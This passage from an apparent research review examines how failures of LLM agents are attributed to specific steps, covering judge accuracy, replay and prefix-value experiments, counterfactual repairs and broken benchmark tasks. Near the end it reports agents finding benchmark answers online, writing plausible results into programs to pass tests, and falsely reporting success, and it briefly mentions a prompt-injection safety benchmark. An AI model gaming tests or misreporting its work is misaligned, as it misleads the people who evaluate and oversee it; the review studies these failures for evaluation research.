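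The prompting methods also ranked in the opposite order from Who&When. The whole-trace method found the right step in 28.1% of runs, and the step-by-step method in 16.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that their traces were too long for the step-by-step method, which adds more text with every call. The best way to prompt a judge may therefore depend on the kind of trace.

More text does not always help the judge, though, because little of the tool output in a coding trace relates to the failure. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) hides most of this output and lets the judge open it on request. It also gives the judge a first guess based on the failed test. On 102 failed coding runs, its exact-step accuracy beat the best rival method's by 10.8% with a reference solution and by 21.6% without one. These runs are tidier than usual, since the researchers kept only those with exactly one failing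 test. The annotators' kappa was 0.78, and correcting the marked step in 30 of the runs and letting the agent continue led all 30 to succeed.

Both results favour a judge that can reach the whole record but doesn't have to read it all at once. Scores are hard to compare across sets, partly because the labels follow different rules. Suppose the Lisbon system had a second agent that checked each reservation before payment, and it didn't notice the missing bag. TraceElephant would label the checker's step as the error, because the run was still recoverable until then. Traverse labels the first mistake, which would be the wrong date at step 1, if that counted as a mistake at all.

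### Planted errors

Human labels are slow to produce, so some researchers plant errors in agents' runs and record where they put them. Who&When Pro contains text traces of 6,257 failed runs made this way, far more than any of the hand-labelled sets.

Planted errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple method that doesn't use a language model to read the trace. The method represents each step by its words and short strings of characters, then learns from labelled runs which step is most likely to be decisive. It found 90.9% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro, but 27.1% of the marked steps in TraceElephant, where the failures occurred naturally.

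Part of this gap comes from run length and training data rather than from planting. Runs average about six steps in Who&When Pro and about 27 in TraceElephant, so a random guess would be right several times as often on Who&When Pro. The method also had nearly 30 times as many runs to learn from on Who&When Pro. A fair test would compare planted and natural errors in runs of the same length, with equal amounts of training data.

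Still, a method based on word patterns probably wouldn't reach 90.9% unless the planted steps had recognisable wording. Natural errors often have no such wording. An agent that misreads a fare writes the same kind of sentence as one that reads it correctly, and its later steps are consistent with the mistake. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can explain real failures. Duan and colleagues trained their method separately on each set, so their results also don't show whether training on planted errors helps with natural ones.

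### Rules that never read the trace

If annotators usually mark the last step of a run as the error, a rule that always picks the last step will score well. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested such rules on several sets of runs. On three groups of τ-bench runs by Llama models, always picking the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat every other method they tried, including a GPT-4o judge that read the runs.

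The reason is mostly how the researchers assigned the labels. Many of these agents gave up and passed the customer to a human without completing the request. No action had made the task impossible, so the researchers marked the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger collection of 596 failures, only 66 had a step after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. In a set of 38 failures with such a step, the best fixed rule scored 44%, about the same as random guessing at 43%.

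The GPT-4o judge may also have used a different definition of the decisive step, because its instructions didn't say that giving up counted. When the researchers added this to the instructions for another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%, still below the 88% achieved by always choosing the last step.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a judge's positional lift, which is

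lift = judge's exact-step accuracy − accuracy of the best fixed rule

The fixed rules are "always first", "always middle" and "always last". A rule that ignores the trace can get a positive lift only if it isn't one of these three. The table shows the lift for the original Who&When results and for the best later scores that Naagarajan and Streif collected.

| Method | Runs | Exact step | Best fixed rule | Lift in points |
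|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | Teams built for each question | 25.4% | 15.9% (first) | +9.5 |
| RAFFLES | Teams built for each question | 51.6% | 15.9% (first) | +35.7 |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | Magentic-One | 8.6% | 12.1% (last) | −3.4 |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | 12.1% (last) | +17.2 |

The criticism invalidates some results but not step attribution in general. The 2025 judge did worse than a fixed rule on the Magentic-One runs, and its lift on the other runs is small enough to be chance. RAFFLES and CHIEF clearly beat the fixed rules, although the margin depends on which rules are included. Including "always the second step", which scores 26.0% on the teams built for each question, would cut RAFFLES's lift to about 26 points. On TRAIL, where errors are spread more widely, the best fixed rules reach only 10% on research questions and 3% on coding tasks.

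### When the judge blames a symptom

An early mistake may look harmless until its consequences appear, so a judge can easily pick a later step instead. Chen and colleagues divided the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant into thirds. The judge found 52% of the marked steps in the last third, 19% in the middle and 8% in the first. It did worst early in the run, when the coordinating agent plans and assigns the work and most of Magentic-One's decisive errors occur.

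Choosing a later step can also change the failure type. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Barke and colleagues had labelled this as invented information. But AgentRx flagged step 51, where a content filter stopped the agent, and the diagnosis became "guardrails triggered". The violation was real, but it came long after the mistake that ruined the run.

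The lean towards later steps doesn't appear everywhere. In TraceElephant, accuracy stayed fairly even across the run for the other two systems. Naagarajan and Streif found the opposite lean on runs where the agent had given up. In 18 of 32 longer runs, GPT-4o, the judge, chose one of the first two steps, while the label was usually near the end. The judge was searching for an early cause, but the label marked the late symptom.

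If the judge tends to label visible symptoms as the cause of failure instead of the earlier mistakes that produced them, planning errors look rarer than they are, and crashes, blocked pages and false reports look more common. Planning errors could also seem to decline between model generations even if the newer model makes just as many. If its runs are longer, early mistakes have more time to produce visible symptoms, and the judge may label those as the cause more often.

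## Experiments that replay or change a failed run

Anyone who names the cause of a failure from a finished trace is guessing how the run would have gone without that cause. Researchers can test the guess by restarting the agent from a point in its run, by correcting a step and letting the agent continue, or by changing the task or the tools.

### Why a finished trace can't settle the cause

Errors often occur together. A coding agent that misunderstands a bug tends to write a bad fix and then a test that misses the problem. A reader can't tell from the trace which of these errors the agent could have made and still completed the task.

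Counting many traces doesn't show whether a feature common among failed runs caused the failures. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from ActBench, a safety test in which harmful instructions reach an agent through its tools or files. Responses from online services carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the tasks. The high share therefore probably reflects how the designers built the benchmark, rather than agents trusting such services too readily.

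Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should restart the agent from that point and change only that thing.

### The chance of success at each step

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measures how an agent's prospects change during a failed run. The prefix value of a point in the run is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there:

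V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, B − t steps left)

Here h_t is everything that has happened up to and including step t, and B is the limit on steps, which was 100. The researchers estimate V by restarting the agent from the same point many times. If 8 of 32 restarts succeed, V is about 0.25. At the start of a run, V is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, it is 0. The drop at step t is

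Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

Here is an invented run in which a coding agent fails to fix a bug:

| Point in the run | V | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | | |
| Step 1: reads the bug report | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Step 2: opens a related file | 0.45 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Step 3: settles on the wrong class as the culprit | 0.05 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Step 4: submits a change to that class | 0 | 0.05 | 10% |

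The drops add up to 0.50, the chance the agent started with. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop, which here is step 3. The paper calls a failure a "cliff" if a single step accounts for at least half of the loss, and "erosion" if the loss is more gradual. If the values had been 0.50, 0.40, 0.28, 0.14 and 0, steps 3 and 4 would have tied at 28% of the loss each, and naming either one as the decisive step would have explained little of the failure.

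The point of no return is the earliest step from which V stays at or below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. With 24 restarts, this requires that none of them succeed.

None of these definitions requires anyone to decide what counts as a mistake, but they do depend on the agent. A stronger model that took over at step 3 might correct the wrong diagnosis and recover, so the point of no return may differ between models.

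### Rebuilding the state

To resume a run partway through, the researchers first have to make the files on the agent's machine match the transcript. They start a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software and files for the task) and re-run the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compare the output, exit code and changed files with the originals, ignoring details such as timestamps and temporary paths. If anything else differs, they drop the trace. Otherwise, they give the agent its recorded messages up to the chosen point, with nothing added, and let it continue with a new random seed and the number of steps it had left. They use the benchmark's own tests to check whether it succeeds.

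To save computation, the researchers begin with eight restarts at every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where the success rate falls by at least 25 percentage points between two of these steps, they test the steps in between to narrow down where the drop occurs. They then use up to 32 restarts on each side of the largest drop. They run more restarts to confirm the point of no return and to test the steps that judges have named. The procedure took an average of 331 restarts per trace, including 55 for the judges' steps.

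A rebuilt state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment whose tools failed at random. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, but when tools failed 20% of the time, the copies departed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The snapshots did not record the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this. However, the final results never changed, and the experiment used a fixed script instead of a model, so it isn't clear how often such a mismatch would affect conclusions about a real agent.

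Replay is harder outside a test environment. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as obstacles. If the Lisbon agent had used a real airline, fares could have changed before anyone restarted it.

### Where judges' labels fall on the curves

The main agent in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, in a simple coding harness. It made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times, because the curve for a task it never solves is flat at zero. They built curves for 47 failed runs.

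Four OpenAI models then judged the traces using Traverse's prompt for finding the first mistake. They named a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. A person with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the same runs without seeing the curves or the judges' answers.

| Position of the label | Four judges | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the decisive drop | 7 | 2 |
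| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |

At 107 of the 162 steps that the judges named, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop. This is the study's strongest result, because it doesn't depend on finding the decisive step. The measurements are noisy, with as few as 16 restarts on each side. They would miss a real drop from 40% to 30% about a third of the time, but a drop from 50% to 20% only about 5% of the time. So the judges may have named some slightly harmful steps, but they rarely named very harmful ones.

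The finding that only 7 labels matched the decisive step needs more caution. In simulated repeats, the researchers' own procedure found the same decisive step only 28% of the time, so even a perfect judge would have seemed to miss most decisive steps. The failure was also gradual in 30 of the 47 runs, often with no single step worth naming. Some labels may also be right by Traverse's rule, since the first mistake need not be the most damaging one. The best judges did beat chance. On average, 16% of a run's loss fell within one step of their labels, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step.

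The researchers mixed ten successful runs in with the failed ones. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each reported a mistake in eight of the successful runs, GPT-5.5 in four and o3 in three. The human annotator reported a mistake in only one, but still placed 18 of 23 labels after the decisive drop in success rate. The researchers could test ten of the steps the annotator labelled, and the success rate did not drop at five of them. Careful reading seems to prevent false alarms without showing where a run lost its chance of success, although this is based on one person's labels.

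The judges also agreed with one another less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that judges of different lineages named the same step on 21 of 57 traces. That figure is for the pair that agreed most often, GPT-5.5 and o3, and it includes successful runs and cases where both answered "no mistake". The pair agreed on 14 of the 47 failed runs. Judges from all three lineages agreed on only 3 of the 57 traces.

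One run helps explain why labels often come late. The agent had to fix the spacing of subfigures in Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5, it read the code for subfigures, and 9 of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6, it ran a harmless file search because it had decided that a different class must control the spacing, and none of the 32 restarts from there succeeded. Three judges named step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 named step 49, a test run that passed.

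In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. Edits made up 6% of the decisive steps but 31% of the steps judges named. Anyone who counted failure types from the judges' steps could conclude that the agent was bad at writing code, when it had often gone wrong while working out what to change.

A second agent, built on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results on 60 failed runs. Success did not drop at 63% of the labelled steps, only 14 of 217 labels fell on the decisive drop, and both GPT-6 judges found mistakes in all ten successful runs. But 58% of this agent's restarts ran out of steps, well above the 35% maximum the researchers had set, so its curves partly reflect the step limit.

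### What a restart is worth

The same measurements can show when an agent should use its remaining steps to restart the task. The researchers define the restart point as the first step at which starting over gives a chance of success at least ten percentage points higher than continuing. They estimate that restarting there would raise success on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

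This comparison is biased towards the curves. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a system using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, but they counted the successes that the judges would have interrupted. On the failed runs alone, restarting at either GPT-6 judge's label gives an expected success rate of 32%, slightly better than the 29% for the measured restart points. The newest judges' main weakness for this purpose is therefore that they flag runs that would have succeeded.

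Real restarts provide better evidence. The researchers ran the agent afresh eight times for each of the 30 traces with a restart point. These runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for carrying on. In 13 of the traces, the restart point was the beginning, where restarting and carrying on are the same thing, and the two rates were almost equal, at 26% and 27%. In the other 17, fresh runs succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for carrying on. Some of this gap may be luck, since the researchers chose points where carrying on looked unpromising.

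All these results come from two Qwen models in one harness on one benchmark. The main agent's 47 runs cover only tasks with middling success rates, and the researchers could faithfully replay only 74% of the traces they tried. The results leave out tasks that an agent never solves, which matter for forecasting because a stronger model might begin to solve them. Prefix values can't show why the current model fails those tasks.

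### Correcting a step

Prefix values show when a run became unlikely to succeed, but they don't test what would have prevented the failure. Researchers can test this by correcting the suspected mistake and letting the agent continue. Even if the agent then succeeds, it might have done so on a second try without the correction.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo to account for failed runs that would succeed on a retry without any correction. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and replaces one action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The researchers then repeat this with the agent's original action and subtract that success rate from the first. When they restarted 62 failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the restarts succeeded. The figure was only 6.9% for another set of failures they cite, so researchers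 need to measure it separately for each agent and set of tasks.

One of the runs shows that a failure can have more than one good repair. The agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries and sent an email that lacked required information. Nine of 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and 43 of 45 restarts with these rewrites succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34. Three of five restarts then succeeded, while none did with the original action. A benchmark that accepted only one step would have marked one of these repairs wrong.

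Agreement with other models on which step to choose was also a weak predictor of successful repair. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth in successful repairs. That ranking is uncertain because none of the differences between the models was statistically significant.

A successful repair also does not prove that the replaced step was the original mistake. In the Lisbon trace, the agent misread the fare at step 3, but replacing the payment at step 4 with a check of the bag allowance could still save the booking.

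Two steps can also cause a failure together. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility between interacting steps by how much each changes the outcome on average. In a synthetic test where two steps interacted and a third did nothing, their scores were 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0. *CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces steps and re-runs what follows, but when it can't run the code it predicts the outcome, so those results still depend on guesswork.

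### DoVer's edits to plans and instructions

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected causes of failure in Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several other agents. A language model splits a failed run wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, then names a suspected mistake in each part. It rewrites the plan or an instruction at the point of the suspected mistake, and the system runs again from there three times.

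An edit validates the suspected cause if at least two of the three restarts succeed. If fewer succeed but at least two carry out the edit, the cause is partly validated if they also get more than 20% further through the task's milestones, and refuted if they don't. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive.

| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
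| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA questions used in Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that DoVer confirms or rules out most suspected causes, but 123 of the 234 edits in the table were inconclusive. Often the agents didn't follow the edited instruction. These cases still helped reveal missing tools. In one, the orchestrator told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved PDF handling, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

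The validated cases are weaker evidence than they seem because the experiment had no control that restarted runs with the original instruction. Some runs might have succeeded without an edit. The model that wrote the edits also saw the correct answer to the task, so an edit could contain a hint as well as a correction.

DoVer could also refute a real cause if a run contains two serious mistakes, because correcting only one may not save the run. Refutations are clearest when the trace itself contradicts the explanation. In one run, the suspected problem was that the web agent couldn't find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file again made no difference.

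Ma and colleagues also reviewed 29 of Who&When's human labels and judged 14 of them uncertain. In nine of those 14, the agents had tried several approaches, each of which could go wrong in its own way, so it made little sense to pick a single decisive step for the whole run.

### Changing the tools

Song, Su and colleagues (*Aegis*, 2025) changed the agent's tools instead of its individual steps. They collected 142 failed traces from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, covering customer service for an airline and a shop, file management, medical records and sales data. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first subtask that failed, ignoring errors that the agent corrected. They then looked for a change to the tools that would address each failure.

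| Failure mode | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't find all the data | Reads only part of a patient's records | The tool reports how many records there are |
| Loses track of its position | Edits files in the wrong folder | The tool states the current folder |
| Mishandles a tool's output | Picks the wrong item as the most expensive | The tool also returns the items sorted by price |
| Breaks a rule | Changes a booking that the airline's policy protects | The tool rejects the change |
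| Ignores the user's instruction | Writes its own text into a file | None |
| Runs out of turns or tokens | Fetches a customer's profile and orders separately | One call returns both |

One agent gathered the right customer-service times but calculated the wrong average. When Song and colleagues gave the model only the list of times, it consistently got the average right. They conclude that the other material in the agent's context had distracted it. This is plausible, but the isolated test was also easier, because the model didn't have to work out which numbers it needed or what to do with them. Either way, a label such as "calculation error" would wrongly suggest that the model couldn't do the arithmetic.

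The changes raised average success rates by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the type of work. The gain was smaller on new tasks (7.0 points) than on those the researchers had studied (11.8 points). These results show that the environment contributed to the failures, as the ChatDev redesigns did for MAST, but they don't confirm each explanation, because a tool that sorts items by price prevents sorting errors whatever their cause. The models are also old, and irrelevant information may affect newer ones less.

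Removing one failure mode often exposed another. On the medical tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 11 of 30 runs, ten of them because it didn't find all the data. The new tools eliminated this failure mode, but the agent then read more records, and four runs ran out of tokens. A fifth broke a rule. Eliminating the cause of ten failures therefore reduced total failures by only six, from 11 to 5. Labels for the first failure can overstate the benefit of a repair because they don't show what would have gone wrong next.

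### Testing an explanation on new tasks

A real cause should also produce similar failures in other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) tests explanations this way. Suppose an agent calculates a total but never saves the required report. A language model identifies the condition that may have triggered the error, in this case having to save a file after a calculation. It then builds "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, data or file format. The same agent attempts these tasks, and a judge decides whether the error has recurred.

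The study covers 22 pairings of model and harness and collected 1,244 explained failures. Most of these explanations never went through the sibling test. In the part of the study that reports test results, 119 of 239 explanations reached it:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| It recurred in some, but less than two thirds | 26 |
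| It recurred in none | 48 |
| The agent attempted fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with at least three siblings, only 21% met the study's standard for a recurring behaviour. For about half, the behaviour did not recur at all. The original failure may have depended on something specific to its task, the explanation may have been wrong, or the new tasks may not have reproduced the right condition.

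Recurrence doesn't establish the cause either, because the researchers didn't build matching tasks without the suspected trigger. Suppose an agent forgets to save its work in 30% of runs, regardless of the task. If it attempts each of three sibling tasks three times, the error will appear in at least two of the tasks 73% of the time. The explanation would then usually pass the test even if the suspected trigger had no effect.

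Huang and colleagues also group the failures by cause and write a description for each group. People accepted 90% of these descriptions and correctly rejected 83% of similar ones from other groups. This shows that the descriptions fit the explanations, but not that the explanations are right.

The groups are narrow, with 536 descriptions for 1,244 failures. This can help a developer, who needs to know whether an agent stopped before saving a file or tried to save it and failed. But it makes models hard to compare, because only 27 of 565 groups contained failures from more than one pairing of model and harness.

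### Counting with labels that aren't causes

A label can be worth counting even if it doesn't identify a cause. An airline can use the rate of "false report of success" to measure how often its agent tells customers that a booking is right when it isn't. If the rate falls, customers are better off, whatever the reason. For this purpose, the label needs a clear definition and a judge whose errors are known.

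To predict the effect of a change, researchers need to know how many of the labelled runs would succeed without the labelled failure, and the labels don't contain that information. If agents mostly loop once a run is already lost, for example, a new model that never loops might fail almost as often.

Researchers could find out by testing a random sample. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept attribution methods that take less computation if researchers have checked them against a representative set of replayed cases. The procedure in *ReplayRCA* needs ten restarts for each suspected cause, five with the correction and five with the placebo. Testing 100 labelled failures would take 1,000 restarts, about as many as three prefix-value curves. If the corrections raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, researchers could estimate that fixing the labelled errors would save about 40% of the failed runs. The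 estimate would apply only to that agent, so researchers would need a new sample for a new model.

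## Checks against successful runs, broken tasks and other harnesses

Replaying failed runs takes a lot of computation, but researchers can rule out many wrong explanations with less. They can look for the same failure mode in successful runs, check that the failed tasks were possible to pass, and run the same model in a different harness.

### The same failure in successful runs

A failure mode that is as common in successful runs as in failed ones does little to explain failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* uses MAST's definitions to compare how often failure modes appear in failed and successful runs of agents that diagnose outages in cloud software. "Incorrect verification", where an agent checks its work but accepts a wrong result, appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

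How well the label predicts failure also depends on how often the agent fails overall. If F is the agent's failure rate, and the label appears in a fraction a of failed runs and b of successful ones, then

P(failure | label) = a·F / (a·F + b·(1 − F))

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, Gemini found 75.5% of an outage's true causes, Kimi K2 found 28.6% and GPT-OSS-120B found 12.4%. The last two columns below treat these shares as rough success rates.

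| Model | Label in failed runs | Label in successful runs | Failure rate, all runs | Failure rate, runs with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | 25% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 88% | 93% |

The label more than doubles the chance that a Gemini run failed. For GPT-OSS-120B, it raises that chance by only about five percentage points, because nearly all its runs fail. The 50% figure for GPT-OSS-120B is also unreliable. If success means finding every cause, at most 13 of its 105 runs succeeded, so 50% would be only about six runs.

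Some of the gap comes from the definition, because a judge can hardly call a check incorrect without deciding that the result was wrong, and wrong results make runs fail.

Sebin and colleagues analysed 310 traces from the same three models and found the same 52-point gap for Gemini, so the two publications probably describe the same traces and count as one piece of evidence. They separate "fatal" failure modes, which are strongly associated with failed runs, from recoverable ones, and write that when a fatal one occurs, "the run is likely dead". Their main example of a fatal failure is incorrect verification, but by the estimate above, about 40% of Gemini's runs with incorrect verification still succeeded. The division is also inconsistent, because incorrect verification appears on their list of recoverable failures too.

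The comparison is more useful for step repetition, the most common mode in MAST. It appeared in 59% of Gemini's failed runs and 71% of its successful ones, and in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Sebin and colleagues suggest that repetition can be useful, as when an agent rechecks a measurement to see whether a service is recovering. That explanation doesn't fit *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, where agents worked from saved data that didn't change. Most of the repeated tool calls there were retries of calls that had already failed, so the repetition looks more like wasted effort than careful checking. But it was at least as common in Gemini's successful runs, which is another reason to doubt that a loop detector would fix many failed ones.

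### A larger comparison, with a warning

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. GPT-5 then answered yes/no questions about 1,634 of the traces, which came from AssistantBench (time-consuming web searches), SciCode (programming scientific algorithms) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research from its code). Each cell shows how often GPT-5 found a problem in failed runs, then in successful ones.

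| Problem | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | 67% / 45% | 11% / 0% | 63% / 28% |
| Used a tool badly | 32% / 25% | 98% / 100% | 90% / 84% |
| Met a barrier in the environment | 56% / 2% | 44% / 28% | 40% / 11% |

Bad tool use appeared in almost every run on SciCode and CORE-Bench, so it barely distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. A developer who read only the failed SciCode runs would find a tool error in 98% of them and might easily conclude that tool errors were the main problem.

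The largest gap in the table, for environment barriers on AssistantBench, is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge was told to report a barrier only if the run ended without a final answer, usually because the browser had crashed, and a run without an answer is very unlikely to succeed. Similarly, no successful SciCode run "broke an instruction" because that label meant the final program wasn't valid Python.

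Agents that checked their work succeeded more often on all three benchmarks. On SciCode, the success rate was 50% with a check and 27% without one. But an agent has to get far enough to have something to check, so some of the agents that checked may already have been doing well. On CORE-Bench, checking meant producing the required output files before writing the report, which an agent can do only after it has the code running. The difference in success rate there was just 3.5 percentage points.

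People reviewed samples of the problems the judge reported and confirmed between 87% and 100% of them. They didn't measure how many problems it missed. If it missed more in successful runs than in failed ones, all the gaps in the table are too large.

Kapoor and colleagues say they can't tell from their counts whether fixing a failure would lead to success or only expose the next error. Finding out would have required replaying the runs with each error corrected, which was beyond their budget.

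Timing can distort comparisons too. Zhao and colleagues found that visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed command-line runs, at 74% and 72%. But 92% of the successful agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed ones. How an agent reacts to errors probably does matter, but timing may exaggerate this gap. For failed runs, the count stops when recovery becomes impossible (lock-in), at a median of step 12. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16, so many of the failed agents may have had nothing to respond to before the count stopped.

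The successful runs also have to be real successes. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench where an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. The official harness for τ-bench Airline included test tasks among the examples it showed to agents. The researchers discovered this only after spending $1,000 on runs, and they dropped those results. If they had kept such runs as successes, ordinary failure modes might have looked harmless because agents that cheated also showed them.

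### When harder tasks create the pattern

Failed runs tend to come from harder tasks, and hard tasks change how agents behave. This can make a harmless behaviour look damaging, or even make a helpful one look harmful. Here is an invented example with 200 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| Tasks | Short runs that failed | Long runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 90 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
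| Hard | 9 of 10 (90%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| All | 27 of 100 (27%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

Long runs fail less often than short ones at each level of difficulty, but more than twice as often overall because agents spend more steps on hard tasks. A developer who cut runs short because of the overall rates in the bottom row would make the agent worse.

Pooling traces from different models creates the same problem. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that weaker models used about six times as many tokens as frontier models to reach correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On easy tasks, weaker models typically took extra turns because they misunderstood instructions and repeated tool calls. When traces are pooled, these behaviours will be associated with failure partly because weaker models show them more often and also fail more often.

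Kirgis and colleagues recommend first reporting how common a label is in successful and failed runs, then comparing the success rates of runs with and without it, using a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks and models. They advise against making causal claims without an experiment.

The simplest way to hold difficulty constant is to compare successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. This only works for tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds. If every attempt fails, the task itself may be broken.

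### Tasks that a correct solution can fail

A task that no agent passes may be too hard for current agents, or it may be broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly, and argues that researchers must work out why the agents failed before treating the failures as evidence that the agents lack ability.

The Harbor researchers did this kind of check and found that broken tasks were common. They began with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to check whether the tests matched the instructions and whether the difficulty came from the work itself, which left 307 tasks. Fourteen people reviewed the remaining tasks. Across more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

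Agents rarely pass broken tasks, so these collect among the hardest ones, and the one-third share can't be extended to all benchmark tasks. The share among all 1,311 hard tasks could be higher, though, because Gemini had already removed over three quarters of them before people reviewed the rest.

The table gives examples from Harbor's review and from τ-bench Airline. The last column shows how a judge that trusted the test might label the failure.

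| Benchmark | What is wrong | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | The test waits for simulated events that never happen, so every run times out | Timeout |
| SWE-bench Pro | The test requires exact identifiers and log formats that the instructions never mention | Hidden-test regression |
| CRustBench | The test accepts only one interface for a translated program, although others would be correct and safe | Hidden-test regression |
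| τ-bench Airline | The expected answer includes a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbids | Request not completed |
| τ-bench Airline | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price | False report of success |

All these labels describe the failure as the agent's fault. The GAIA2 fault was in the software that connected the benchmark to Harbor, so it could have appeared in Harbor's results even if the original task worked properly. Running the reference solution might not reveal the SWE-bench Pro fault, because a solution written alongside the test can contain the exact strings the test requires.

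### How one benchmark's scores doubled

Broken tasks can distort a benchmark's results. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline, of which nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They had run 13 agents and measured the share of tasks that each would pass five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share from 20.8% to 40.0%.

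These averages imply that agents could reliably pass only about 2% of the faulty tasks, and that about 60% of the tasks an agent couldn't reliably pass were faulty. A count of failure modes on the original benchmark would therefore largely reflect mistakes in the benchmark.

Some increase was to be expected, since the researchers began with tasks that agents almost never passed. But they checked every task by hand and didn't remove any just for being hard. A separate team at Amazon reached a similar list, agreeing with the researchers on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa 0.64).

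Language models were less reliable at telling faulty tasks from sound ones. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine sound ones. A developer who removed every task that GPT-5 flagged would lose almost half of the sound tasks, along with any real failures on them.

Broken tasks can also affect findings about failure modes. In *From Features to Actions* (2026), a judge found inconsistent tracking of the booking's state 2.7 times as often in failed τ-bench Airline runs as in successful ones. The paper takes this as a sign that errors build up over a run, but the figure covers all of the benchmark's tasks, including the broken ones. If an answer key has the wrong date of birth, an agent that gives the correct one would count as a failure, and a judge might well report a problem with the agent's tracking. The gap could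 shrink or grow if the comparison covered only the 25 sound tasks.

Automatically generated tests can also be wrong. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write new versions of a simulated online shop and then tested the shop's code. They attribute 51% of the failed tests to faults in the tests themselves, although a second breakdown in the paper gives 36%.

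### Why better models don't remove these failures

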